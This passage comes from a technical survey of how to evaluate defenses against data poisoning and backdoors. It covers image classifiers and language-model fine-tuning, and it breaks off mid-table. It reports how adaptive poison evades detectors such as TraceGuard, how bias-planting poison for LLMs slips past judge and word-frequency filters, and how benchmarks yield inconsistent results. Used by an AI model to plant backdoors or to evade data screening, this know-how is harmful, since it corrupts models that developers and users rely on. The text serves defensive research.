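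Mo and colleagues also built "enhanced" attacks, which combine helpers and partial triggers with a trigger that leads to different labels depending on the input. TED-LaST's F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, never fell below 85.6%. However, none of these attacks targeted the sequence of ranks that TED-LaST measures, so they were static attacks against TED-LaST. An adaptive attack would try to keep triggered images close to the target class from the earliest layers.

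Adding tricks doesn't necessarily make an attack harder to detect, either. On GTSRB, SCAn had an F1 score of 1.9% against Adaptive-Blend but 95.2% against one of the attacks that combined all three tricks. The combined attacks also had a baseline poison rate of 1%, over three times the payload rate in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. Qi and colleagues had found that extra payload made their attacks easier to detect.

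### Traits the attacker can't afford to lose

Li and colleagues asked which traits poisoned samples need in order to work. Many detectors look for differences that poisoned samples happen to have but don't need, and an attacker can easily remove those. A few poisoned samples in a large dataset have to push training in the same direction, so they should share some pattern and reinforce one another. If an attacker removed that pattern, the attack would fail.

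The TraceGuard filter looks for signs of this shared influence, such as repeated phrases attached to otherwise different images. It takes its features from CLIP, a public image-text model. It keeps CLIP's weights fixed, so helper images in the suspect data can't change those features. But an attacker can download CLIP and optimize the poison against it.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues made weaker versions of five attacks without changing the amount of poison. As the attacks grew stronger, the poisoned samples moved further from the clean ones on TraceGuard's measures. This supports the idea that poison with more influence is more visible, but only for attackers who aren't trying to hide. Adaptive tests are needed to show whether an attacker can break this link.

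Li and colleagues adapted three attacks, two of which behaved largely as the theory predicts. When the attacker reworded the poisoned text in the first, MP-Nav, TraceGuard still detected all the poisoned samples. When the attacker altered the images to evade the filter, the attack's success rate fell from 94.33% to 3.89% even with no filter in place. The second attack, BadCLIP++, also lost most of its strength when the attacker altered the images.

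The third was the text-trigger backdoor described earlier, where rewording let most of the poison past the filter. The reworded attack was no weaker than the original. Without a filter, its ASR averaged 33.88%, compared with 26.46% for the original, though results varied widely between training runs. An attack therefore doesn't always need every trait that TraceGuard measures.

A separate experiment by Li and colleagues suggests why. They estimated how much individual samples contributed to an attack and compared these estimates with TraceGuard's six measures. The best measure had a correlation of 0.67 with the estimates for BadCLIP++, but none exceeded 0.26 for the text-trigger backdoor. If a measure is only weakly related to how much a sample contributes, an attacker can change the sample's score on it without weakening the attack much, although two attacks are too few to establish this.

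TraceGuard can also fail without an adaptive attacker. In the main experiment, it removed all the BadCLIP++ poison, which made up about 0.3% of the data, judging by the reported removal rates. When Li and colleagues resampled the data to vary the poison rate, it removed none of the poison at any of the four nonzero rates they tried below 5%. Switching to another version of CLIP cut its TPR on the original BadCLIP++ data to 1%. A test of a filter like this should vary both the sampled data and the model that supplies the features.

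These results for TED-LaST and TraceGuard all come from the detectors' own designers. SCAn withstood its designers' month-long search, but on CIFAR-10 it then missed every payload image in two attacks that another group designed by hand. That is a reason to wait for other researchers to test TED-LaST and TraceGuard.

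## Attack experiments on filters for language-model training data

It is easy to check whether a backdoor in an image classifier works, because the model either labels a picture of a dog with the trigger as "truck" or it doesn't. Language models write free text, and an attacker may want to shift a model's attitude, for instance to make it favor a company or a politician. Such an attack can succeed without any single answer being wrong. If a model names the United Kingdom as its favorite country, that is suspicious only if it does so far more often than it would have without the poison.

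Developers already run web text and code through automatic quality rules, but these mostly check format. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a service that feeds deliberately flawed code to AI companies' web crawlers. About two thirds of its samples contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet a public cleaning pipeline kept 93.6% of them, compared with 95.0% of real source code. A filter has to assess meaning to catch poison like this, so a language model is the obvious candidate.

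### Measuring success on text

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and measure than attacks on classifiers. A poisoner's goal may be "harmful content" or "misinformation", which have no formal definition. Later training can overwrite the poison, so the result depends on when the tester measures it. The tester also needs a copy of the model trained on clean data for comparison, and one training run can cost millions of dollars for the largest models.

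Strong attacks are also harder to find for text than for images, because text consists of separate words and an attacker can't make the tiny adjustments that gradient descent relies on. Rando and colleagues note that in 2025 people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did. A failed automated search is therefore even weaker evidence that a filter is robust when the filter is for text rather than images.

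Many testers use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues see several problems with this. Judges are less accurate than people, and many count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. An attack can also mislead the judge along with the model under test. If the defense uses a model similar to the judge, the two may make the same mistakes. At the extreme, a defense that uses the judge itself as its filter gets a perfect score.

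Using the same language model to screen the training data and to score the trained model for bias is a serious problem when testing poison filters. If the model can't detect a certain kind of bias, it will let the poison through and then miss the bias in the trained model, so the attack will appear to have failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how unreliable automated judges can be on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Human labelers checked 6,642 responses that one judge had classed as harmful and agreed with it on only about 22% of them. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample left out responses that the first judge had classed as safe, including most outright refusals, so judges would score higher on an ordinary mix of responses.

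The judge's errors particularly inflated the measured success of an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the response most likely to count as harmful. With that many attempts, some apparent successes will be the judge's mistakes. A tester who tries many triggers on a poisoned model and reports the highest attack success rate (ASR) runs the same risk.

### Testing filters that know the attack

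Draganov and colleagues chose an attack goal they could measure by counting answers, so they didn't need a judge. In their scenario, a developer fine-tunes a model on a version of Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions and answers, in which the answers are very short. The attacker wants the model to favor one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. After training, the researchers asked each model 50 variations of a question such as "Name your favorite religion", with answers limited to five words, and counted how many named the target.

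Counting how often a model names something doesn't show whether the model likes it, so the researchers also asked for the model's least favorite. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, named Stalin as its least favorite leader 36% of the time after training on clean data, but never after training on pro-Stalin poisoned data.

The experiments then tested two kinds of filter, each in a basic and an oracle form. In the basic form, the defender suspects poisoning but knows neither the method nor the target.

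One filter was the language-model judge, whose two forms work as described earlier. The other filter looked for words that are unusually common in the suspect data. For each word $w$, it computed

$$r(w) = \frac{f_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{f_{\text{reference}}(w) + \lambda/|D_{\text{reference}}|},$$

where $f$ is the word's share of all the words in a dataset and the small term with $\lambda = 1$ prevents division by zero. The filter removed every sample containing a word whose ratio exceeded a threshold. The basic form used the ordinary Alpaca answers as its reference. The oracle form used a clean version of the suspect dataset, so that the poison was the only difference between the two.

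The researchers also tried having another model paraphrase every answer, without deleting any. As a control, they removed 10% of the samples at random.

Draganov and colleagues tested the filters on known attacks before running them on their own. The basic word filter and the basic judge both removed every poisoned sample from a backdoor dataset triggered by the odd word "BadMagick". The word filter removed no clean samples, and the judge removed 6% of them. On two subtler attacks, the oracle judge caught all the poisoned samples, while the oracle word filter caught all of them in one attack and none in the other. Without this check, a low score on the new attack might have reflected only a bug or a bad prompt in the filters.

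### What the filters caught

None of these filters flagged more than 6% of the new poison.

| Filter | TPR across the four targets | Share of clean data flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequency, basic | 4.1–5.1% | 3.6% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 4.3–5.4% | – |
| Judge, basic | 0.1–1.2% | 7.8% |
| Judge, oracle | 1.4–5.8% | – |

Every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so the share that a filter removed is its TPR, and the FPR has to come from a separate clean dataset. The basic filters flagged the poison about as often as clean data, or less often. Random removal of 10% of the samples caught 10% of the poison, more than any of the four filters caught. The clean-data figures cover only the basic forms of the filters, so to interpret the oracle judge's 5.8%, a tester would need to know how often the same judge, given the same description of the attack, flags clean answers.

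The judge's rates are low partly because the researchers had already used the same model to screen the poison for visible signs of the target. The test is still fair, since an attacker with access to the filter's model could do the same. But the screening makes the ASR after filtering more informative than the TPR. The next table shows the ASR after filtering for GPT-4.1 and two of the targets.

| Training data | Names Catholicism | Names the UK |
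|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2% | 2% |
| Poisoned, no filter | 80% | 44% |
| Random 10% removed | 64% | 50% |
| Word frequency, basic | 74% | 54% |
| Word frequency, oracle | 80% | 52% |
| Judge, basic | 74% | 58% |
| Judge, oracle | 66% | 56% |
| Paraphrased | 44% | 44% |

In the Catholicism column, the oracle judge seems to have lowered the ASR from 80% to 66%, but the control, random removal, lowered it to 64%. For the UK, the ASR was higher with every filter than without one, probably because of noise. With 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even before counting differences between training runs.

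The results are steadier when averaged over all four targets and four models. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 51% with no filter, 56% after random removal, 48% after the oracle judge and 36% after paraphrasing. Paraphrasing gave a lower ASR than random removal in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and target, and a lower ASR than no defense in 12, so Draganov and colleagues seem too harsh on it when they call the reductions marginal. The ASR after paraphrasing was still far above the clean-data rate, which was close to zero.

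### Why an oracle filter is a useful test

When a filter fails, a defender usually can't tell whether more information would have helped. The oracle form tests this by giving the judge the attack's target and method. If the judge still fails, it is unlikely to succeed without that information. Improving the basic judge's search for suspicious themes would then be of little use, since the search could at best find what the oracle was already given.

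An oracle filter's success is much weaker evidence. The oracle judge caught all the poison in the two subtler attacks used to check it, but it had a description that a real defender wouldn't have had.

An oracle result also applies only to filters of the same kind, and knowing how an attack works doesn't mean knowing what the poisoned samples look like. For example, the oracle judge was told to look for religious themes in the Catholicism data, but the earlier screening had already removed most of the obvious ones. Draganov and colleagues therefore also trained a classifier on labeled examples of clean data and of poison for each target. It chose the correct class out of five 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so individual samples carried some signal.

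Filtering with this classifier stopped the pro-Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, cutting the attack success rate (ASR) from 65% to zero. The other three attacks still worked, with ASRs of 34% to 56%. The filtered datasets were much smaller than the original, at 4,266 to 11,965 samples, so part of the reduction in ASR could come from having less data. Training on random subsets of the same size would have controlled for this.

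### Limits of the experiment

The main datasets were entirely poisoned, which is realistic only if the attacker supplies the whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues ran Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE on numerical representations of the text, and none of the three stopped the attack. These tests are uninformative because the detectors rely on differences between poisoned and clean examples, and the main datasets contained no clean examples.

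A second experiment partly addresses this objection. It used a backdoor that made models favor Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and half of its 50,000 samples were clean. The backdoor survived both the oracle judge and paraphrasing, although half is still a very large share for an attacker to control.

Smaller amounts may not be enough because this attack depends on the percentage of poisoned samples in the data. In one test, 2,000 poisoned samples mixed with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. A defender with enough trusted data could therefore weaken the attack by diluting the poison, without having to identify any poisoned samples.

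Filters can also miss poison that makes up a small share of the data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on 100 poisoned samples among 5,040 benign ones. The detectors flagged the 2% of samples they rated most suspicious. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison, though it did far better than random flagging.

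The results are also limited to short answers, because Draganov and colleagues studied a setting in which the developer wants brief replies and measured success with questions that allow five words. A model that names the UK as its favorite country may not favor it in a long answer about trade policy. The experiments also covered only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so they don't show whether the bias would survive further training of other kinds.

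The researchers thought the samples looked harmless, but they didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern. Although the attack was hard to filter, a developer might notice it from the damage to the model. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, after fine-tuning on clean short answers, but only 23% to 36% after fine-tuning on the poisoned ones. GPT-4.1 fell from 70% to between 50% and 64%.

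Cost limited the researchers to one training run for most conditions. The overall result is secure, because the ASR stayed high across 96 runs with the main defenses and the control, and was near zero after clean training. But the data can't support ranking similar filters. For instance, the ASR was lower with the oracle judge than with random removal in 14 of 16 combinations, but lower than with no filter in only nine.

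### A signal in the dataset as a whole

If the poison changes the model, the dataset must contain some signal, even if no single sample reveals it. Suppose the poison shifts some measure of tone by 0.05 standard deviations. A filter that removes the most extreme 5% of clean samples would remove about 5.5% of the poisoned ones, hardly better than chance. But the average of 10,000 samples varies 100 times less than a single sample, so the same shift is five standard errors and easy to detect.

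Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, used averaging to identify a dataset's bias. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean models' answers to the same prompts, and averaged the results over the dataset. They then found the 20 closest terms in a list of candidate topics. When they knew which model had written the poisoned data and had clean answers from it, these terms pointed to the actual bias 97% of the time and to any given wrong one 7% of the time. When they had to use other models for comparison, the rates were 57% and 11%.

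A defender could use this method to reject a dataset or investigate its source, but not to clean it, because it doesn't identify poisoned samples. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets with one bias each. If only a tenth of the samples were poisoned, the shift in the average would be about a tenth as large. The method detects the topic but not the attitude toward it, so a dataset that criticizes Catholicism might look much like one that praises it. Nobody had designed the poison to evade the method, so it still needs to be tested against an adaptive attacker.

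### When a filter ranks the data backwards

A filter's scores can also contain a strong signal even when its TPR is low. At a 5% FPR, the filter for unusual text in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* caught only 2.80% of the poison on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and none on the other two tasks.

These TPRs make the filter look useless, but they reflect only one threshold. The AUROC, the same measure as the AUC defined earlier, covers the whole ranking. For a random poisoned sample $x_p$, a random clean sample $x_c$ and a suspicion score $s$, it is

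$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_p) > s(x_c)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} P\big(s(x_p) = s(x_c)\big).$$

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. A score of 0 means that every poisoned sample ranks as less suspicious than every clean one. Reversing a ranking changes its AUROC to $1 - \text{AUROC}$, so reversing a ranking that scores 0 makes it perfect. The table also covers the high-loss filter, with loss measured after the model had trained on the poisoned data for two passes.

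| Task | Unusual text | Reversed | High loss | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.029 | 0.971 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 0.098 | 0.902 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that sound risky) | 0.084 | 0.916 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

On MMLU, the score for unusual text is a weak signal in either direction. The other five results are strong signals that a test that checks only one direction would count as failures. A tester should check both directions before concluding that a score can't detect an attack.

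A real defender would have to know in advance whether poisoned examples have higher or lower loss than clean ones. Removing samples at both extremes avoids this problem but splits the allowance for false positives between them. The direction may also change during training. Because the poisoned examples carry wrong answers, their loss is probably high at first and low once the model has learned the backdoor. In between, it could pass through the normal range, and a tester who measured it only then would find no signal. Measuring the AUROC at several points in training would show whether this happens.

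The reversed scores were also tested against a static attack, since the poison was not designed to evade a filter that removes low-loss examples. An attacker who expected a filter to remove both very high and very low losses would aim for ordinary values, perhaps by choosing examples that the model learns more slowly. An adaptive test would measure whether the backdoor still works with such examples.

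## Shared benchmarks and the inconsistencies they exposed

The experiments described so far used different datasets, networks, training settings and poison budgets. If one paper's filter removes 90% of the poison and another's removes 70%, the gap may come from the test setup rather than the filters. A shared benchmark runs every method on the same data under the same rules, which makes the results comparable.

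### Four attacks rebuilt in one framework

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark for comparing poisoning attacks on image classifiers. It ran the attacks without a detector to filter the training data, and the paper described adaptive attacks that avoid detection as "relatively unexplored". The results still matter for testing detectors, because testers often take their attacks from the same literature.

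The benchmark study began by re-creating four published attacks, two of which try to make a network misclassify a single target image. In feature collision, the attacker alters a picture of, for example, a frog until the network's internal features for it nearly match those of one particular airplane. The picture keeps the label "frog", and training on it can make the network classify the airplane as a frog. In convex polytope, the attacker alters several pictures so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs.

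The other two attacks are backdoors. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker makes each picture's real content harder to recognize and then adds a small patch, so the network learns to rely on the patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker alters pictures so that they still look ordinary but have internal features in the network like those of patched pictures. The patch never appears in the training data.

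The original papers had tested these attacks in very different ways. For example, the feature collision paper ran 30 trials per experiment, the convex polytope paper ran 50, and the hidden trigger paper ran only ten on CIFAR-10. With ten trials and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials, which cuts the standard error to 5 points, and randomly chose the target and the images to alter in each trial.

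In setups close to the original ones, the attacks succeeded 92%, 88%, 86% and 69% of the time. The researchers then changed one setting at a time.

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimizer, random flips and crops | 51% | 19% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
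| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Network pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

(Two entries show no change because the original setup already met the condition: convex polytope used ResNet-18, and the clean-label backdoor already used different networks for attacker and victim. For convex polytope with standard training, the paper's main text gives 19% and its appendix 12%.)

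Most people train image classifiers with the settings in the second row, which weakened all four attacks. A test of a filter therefore has to use the same training settings with and without the filter. Suppose a tester quotes the published 86% for the clean-label backdoor, runs a filter, retrains with random flips and crops, and measures 1%. The filter would seem to have stopped the attack even if it had removed nothing.

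Architecture mattered just as much. Feature collision worked 92% of the time on a variant of AlexNet, an old design that few people would now use, and 4% of the time on ResNet-18. Even flipping the target picture horizontally cut the attack's success to 7%, so an attacker would struggle to get a real object misclassified without predicting the exact photograph.

### "Clean" images that people would notice

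All four original papers claimed to produce poisoned images that look natural, but Schwarzschild and colleagues found that some of the images didn't. Feature collision, which discourages large changes but sets no limit on them, made one picture of a cat unrecognizable. Convex polytope, which lets each pixel change by up to 25.5 on a scale of 255, covered a picture of an airplane in heavy noise.

With a limit of 8 on the size of the image changes, which is common in work on adversarial examples, feature collision and the clean-label backdoor mostly stopped working, while convex polytope still succeeded 80% of the time. A filter tested on the original, noisy versions of the attacks could get a high TPR by detecting the noise, but that success wouldn't carry over to an attacker who kept the changes small.

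### The same percentage, opposite rankings

Most papers state the poison budget as a percentage. To test whether this makes attacks comparable, Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poison at 1% and varied the training set from 500 images to all 50,000 in CIFAR-10.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
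| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% | 6% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 63% | 88% | 10% | 50% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% | 4% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% | 92% | 53% |

Of the four attacks, convex polytope is the most effective on the smallest dataset and the least effective on the largest, while the clean-label backdoor shows the reverse. Two careful studies could therefore both test at "1% poison" on datasets of different sizes and reach opposite conclusions about which attack is more dangerous.

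Stating a count instead wouldn't fix this. The clean-label backdoor does look as if it needs a minimum number of images, since its success jumps from 4% with 200 to 68% with 400. But convex polytope gets weaker as the number of poisoned images grows a hundredfold. A benchmark has to fix both the count and the dataset size, or vary them separately. (Each attack ran in its own original setup here, so the trends are more reliable than the gaps between columns. In a common setup, the attacks also responded differently to dataset size.)

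The same problem affects filters. A TPR "at 1% poison" could describe a clustering filter facing five poisoned images among 500 or one facing 500 among 50,000, which are different tasks.

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues fixed the datasets, the number of poisoned images and the 8/255 limit, and chose the targets with a published random seed so that every attack faces the same ones. Success rates were mostly far below the original claims. Bullseye polytope, a newer relative of convex polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's pretrained network and 8.5% when the victim used a different one. When the victim trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 2.3% of the time, compared with 26% for *Witches' Brew*, the targeted attack mentioned earlier. On TinyImageNet, a larger dataset, Bullseye polytope had the higher rate, 44% compared with 32%, though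 each figure is based on only 25 trials.

Even a standardized test can produce noisy results. In the CIFAR-10 test with a known network, the paper's main results list a 22% success rate for feature collision, while the full results in the appendix list 16%. With 100 trials, chance alone could produce a gap that size, so a lead of a few points on a benchmark like this means little.

### BackdoorBench

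A benchmark that includes defenses is closer to what a filter's designer needs. In *BackdoorBench*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) provide code for 20 backdoor attacks and 32 defenses. They ran 12 of the attacks against 16 defenses on four image datasets and four network architectures, with poison making up 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data. This gave 11,492 attack-defense pairs. The original 2022 version had 8 attacks, 9 defenses and 8,000 pairs. The expanded version appeared in a journal as *BackdoorBench* (2025).

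A complete grid would have 15,360 pairs, so about a quarter are missing. Some of the missing pairs are impossible, such as those that use a clean-label attack on a single CIFAR-100 class with 5% poison.

The benchmark's code includes the filters Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures, SCAn and SPECTRE, along with newer ones such as Beatrix and AGPD. Most of the other defenses repair a finished model or screen inputs while the model is in use. The 15 defenses that Wu and colleagues discuss in their detailed analysis of poison ratios include only two of these six filters, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures. We can therefore learn less about filters from the benchmark than the total of 11,492 suggests.

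The scoring also suits model repair better than filtering. Wu and colleagues' main summary score, the defense effectiveness rate, is

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{acc}}) + 1}{2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ASR}}$ is the drop in attack success rate and $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ the drop in clean accuracy. A defense that lowers the ASR from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 93% to 91% scores 0.94. One that does nothing scores 0.5. If the attack worked only 20% of the time to begin with, even a perfect defense can't score above 0.6, so averages depend on how many weak attacks the benchmark contains. None of the five metrics is a TPR or an FPR. A filter could throw away a fifth of the clean data without penalty as long as the retrained model stayed accurate.

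The most useful finding is that the results depend heavily on the poison ratio. With the filtering defenses Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, the attack success rate mostly rose with the ratio, which Wu and colleagues attribute to more poison going undetected. With four defenses that fine-tune the finished model, it rose at first and then fell sharply. They suggest that a heavily poisoned model fits its clean data less well, so fine-tuning on clean samples changes it more. A comparison at 10% poison therefore favors fine-tuning over filtering.

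Results changed even more sharply for ABL (Anti-Backdoor Learning), a defense that uses the training loss early in training to isolate suspicious samples, which the model then unlearns. Against a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the 500 samples ABL isolated were all clean when 5% of the training data was poisoned and all poisoned when the rate was 10%. To reach 10%, however, a clean-label attacker has to alter every image in the target class, so ABL's perfect result came at a poisoning rate that few real attackers could reach.

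Low poisoning ratios also reduce the accuracy of other kinds of detector. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) examines methods that inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor. UNICORN's designers had reported 95% detection accuracy against a patch backdoor with 5% poison, but with 0.1% poison its accuracy was 54%. Another method, BTI-DBF, fell from 100% to 72%.

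Rankings also changed with the dataset and the network. Most defenses scored much lower on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets, and Wu and colleagues conclude that tests need to include larger datasets. The simple patch backdoor was easy to remove almost everywhere, but a blended-image attack from 2017 resisted the defenses well on all four datasets. The patch attack worked especially well on VGG19, while three attacks whose triggers vary between images generally did worse there than on the other networks.

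Filters based on training loss are unreliable partly because how fast networks learn poisoned samples depends on the attack. The networks usually learned poisoned samples faster than clean ones, as many researchers had observed, but they learned samples with the small patch more slowly, perhaps because random crops and flips interfere with such a small trigger. A tester who ran only the blended-image attack might wrongly conclude that low early loss is a general sign of poison.

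### Averages hide easy and hard targets

Running more trials makes an average success rate more precise but doesn't show how success varies between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the attacks in Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark to study individual targets. They ran the *Witches' Brew* attack on 100 CIFAR-10 airplane images, trying to get each image misclassified as each of the other nine classes, with eight training runs per combination.

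The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack worked every time for 58.67% of the combinations and less than 40% of the time for 17.44%. Few attackers face an average target, because those who will accept any airplane can choose an easy one, while those who need a particular image may be stuck with a hard one.

Xu and colleagues predict which targets are hard without running an attack. They train the network on clean data many times from different random starting weights and record how often it classifies the target correctly over the course of training:

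$$\text{EPA} = \frac{\sum_{m,n} c_{mn}}{MN}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of training runs and $N$ is the number of passes through the data in each. The term $c_{mn}$ is 1 if the network from run $m$ classifies the target correctly after pass $n$, and 0 otherwise. An image that the network gets right from early on in every run has an EPA (ergodic prediction accuracy) near 1 and should be hard to poison. For the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA, the attack worked 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest.

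The extreme cases make EPA look more predictive than it is. In a random sample of 200 airplanes, the correlation between EPA and this attack's success was only –0.14, compared with –0.51 for Bullseye polytope. Some low-EPA targets may also need little or no poisoning because the network already gets them wrong. In a later part of the study, Xu and colleagues had to discard 1,135 of 9,000 combinations because the clean model already gave the attacker's answer. On TinyImageNet, the attack often did worst on the images that EPA ranked as easiest, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of training images per class.

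The poison budget also matters. For dogs, which are easy to poison, a 1% budget gave success rates of 96% on high-EPA images and 99% on low-EPA images. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%.

Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the hardest targets, since its average success rate overstates the threat if it works only on easy ones. For a filter, the worst case is the most easily attacked targets, because only a few poisoned samples may need to survive filtering for the attack to succeed. A filter that protects the average image could still fail to protect these, so testers should report the ASR after filtering separately for the easiest targets. Xu and colleagues didn't test filters, so the size of this effect is unknown.

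The gap between the average and the extremes is just as wide for language models. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The poisoned examples made the model include a chosen year, animal, place or name in its poems and stories. On the poem task, the average success rate across 16 versions of the attack was 38.8%, but at least one version exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. Mentioning the chosen word five times per poisoned example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate.

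The training method mattered even more. The attack's average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, but only 4.7% when the developer updated the whole model. A filter tested with full-model training would therefore have almost no successful attacks to stop. Like Schwarzschild and colleagues five years earlier, Sun and colleagues benchmarked attacks and left defenses to future work. Other recent benchmarks for generative models do include defenses, such as *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which covers language models.

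### When an adaptive attack becomes a standard test

Benchmarks have improved how researchers compare detectors. *SCR* (2026) compares its detector with eight others, runs each experiment ten times, and by default gives every method that needs clean data the same 30 samples per class. Few older papers were that careful. *SCR* also counts a detector as failing on an attack if its true positive rate (TPR) is below 80%, which is a lenient threshold because a backdoor may need only a little poisoned data to go undetected.

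The deeper limitation is that a benchmark's attacks predate the detector, so a designer can keep adjusting a new detector until it passes. Adding more attacks makes this harder, but a detector that passes 20 static tests still has not been tested against an attacker who is trying to evade it.

*BackdoorBench* has added adaptive attacks to its code, including Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend and the source-specific attack that Tang and colleagues used against Activation Clustering. But an adaptive attack becomes static when a tester runs it unchanged against a different filter.

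Such attacks can even become less effective against the original detectors. *RPP* (2026), a paper on a new detector, tests many older ones on ten ready-made attacks, including the two by Qi and colleagues. The table compares *RPP*'s TPRs with those in the original experiments on CIFAR-10.

| Filter | Adaptive-Patch, original | Adaptive-Patch, *RPP* | Adaptive-Blend, original | Adaptive-Blend, *RPP* |
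|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 10.0% | 85.9% | 13.3% | 83.6% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 91.7% | 0% | 88.0% |

In *RPP*, each of these filters caught more of the two "adaptive" attacks than of any other attack except the plain patch and the blended image. The reason could be the network, the implementation or the poison budget, since these attacks are easier to detect when more images are poisoned. Whatever the reason, a new detector that scores well on these versions has not passed a meaningful adaptive test. Before using a borrowed adaptive attack to test a new filter, a tester should check that the attack still evades the filter it was designed to evade, because if it doesn't, something in the setup has weakened it.

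### Letting the attacker move last

A competition can keep the attacks changing. The *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) covered backdoors, also called trojans, in trained networks. According to its CodaLab page, entrants in one track submitted backdoored networks, and the organizers scored them by how hard they were for several existing detectors to distinguish from clean ones. Entrants in another track built detectors, which the final round tested on networks made with the winning evasive method.

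This is much better than a fixed suite, because the detectors faced an attack that their designers couldn't practice on. But the test wasn't fully adaptive. The evasive track closed on October 24 and the final round opened on November 2, so the winning attackers had worked against the organizers' detectors, not the new ones. A fully adaptive test would require freezing and publishing the detectors first, then giving attackers time to study them.

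A leaderboard can allow for this by staying open to new attacks. *RobustBench* (2020), which ranks defenses against adversarial examples, runs one standard set of attacks on every entry and flags entries where those attacks may be unreliable. It also accepts stronger attacks from outside researchers and lists the worst result found so far in a separate column. A similar leaderboard for poison filters would need to record the budget and the attacker's knowledge for each submitted attack. It would also need to show how much effort outsiders had put into attacking each filter, since a filter that no outsider had attacked would otherwise look the same as one that had survived a dozen serious attempts.

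A benchmark could also fix the rules rather than the attack. It would specify the dataset, the poison budget, and the attacker's knowledge and computing time, and someone would design new poison for each filter. Carlini and colleagues' benchmark for AI agents already works this way for adversarial examples. It provides a fixed set of defenses, and the agent has to break each one. *Claudini* argues that this sort of automated attack research should be the minimum standard for evaluating a defense.

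This would make scores somewhat less comparable, because one filter might face a better-designed attack than another. Giving every attacker the same budget and several attempts would reduce the problem but not remove it, and would take a lot of computing time. Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attacks for one of their comparisons, which was feasible only because CIFAR-10 networks train quickly, and they still dropped the convex polytope attack because a single run took more than an hour.

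The fixed suite would remain useful as a first step. It takes little compute to run, catches implementation mistakes, and eliminates filters that can't stop even old attacks. Researchers could add each new attack to the suite once it had broken a filter, so that later tests would reveal any filter with the same flaw.

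## Measuring the cost of false positives on clean data

Most of the data a filter examines is clean, and many datasets contain no poison at all. A defender who filters every dataset therefore loses some clean data each time, whether or not anyone has attacked.

### When nearly every document is clean

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 documents contains that many. A filter with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 1% flags about 238 poisoned documents and 10,000 clean ones. Only 2.3% of its flags are correct, and about 12 poisoned documents stay in the dataset.

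Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the dataset is poisoned, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

The table applies this formula to a million documents, with the TPR fixed at 95%.

| Poisoned documents | FPR | Poisoned documents flagged | Clean documents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
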